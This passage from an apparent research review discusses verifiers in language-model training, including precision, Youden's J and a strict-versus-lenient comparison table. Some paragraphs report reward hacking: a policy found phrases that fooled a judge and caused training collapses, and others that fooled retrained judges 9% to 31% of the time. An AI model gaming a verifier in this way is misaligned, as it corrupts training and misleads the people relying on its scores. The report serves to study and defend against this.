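Another objection is that this work may barely improve the trained model. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard answer checker on a fixed set of answers, but raised the trained model's accuracy by only 0.8 points. Combining a rule-based checker with a model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a programming model trained with errors in 20% of its groups of answers ended within one point of a model trained without those errors.

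Improving a verifier matters more when the policy can trigger its errors. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers retrained a judge to reject phrases that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives dropped from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all the collapses that had occurred on two sets of problems. But a new search found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

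A better metric can also be worth the effort even if the model does not improve. The repairs to Terminal-Bench made no agent more capable, but they changed some scores by more than 10 points, enough to affect which system a company buys.

### False positives or Youden's index

Researchers disagree about what to look for in a verifier. Some prioritise precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, and so try to minimise false positives. Others recommend maximising J, which counts false positives and false negatives equally. Rad and colleagues favour J but add that, at the same J, false positives often do more damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cannot settle the question because its design does not isolate a general trade-off between precision and the share of correct answers accepted.

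For random errors, the advantage gap J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, suggests that the better choice between a strict and a lenient verifier changes during training. Suppose the strict verifier passes 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while the lenient one passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.60 | 0.75 |
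| Precision when the model is right 20% of the time | 100% | 54% |
| J ÷ σ when the model is right 20% of the time | 1.85 | 1.57 |
| Precision when the model is right 80% of the time | 100% | 95% |
| J ÷ σ when the model is right 80% of the time | 1.20 | 1.88 |

The strict verifier gives the stronger signal while successes are rare, despite its lower J. Once the model is usually right, the lenient verifier gives the stronger signal, because few wrong answers remain for it to accept and the strict one rejects many correct ones. This calculation covers only signal size, and no experiment has tested switching verifiers on this basis.

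Precision and J don't measure whether a policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors, as happened with the word "python". Designers should look for such errors before they use either measure to compare verifiers.
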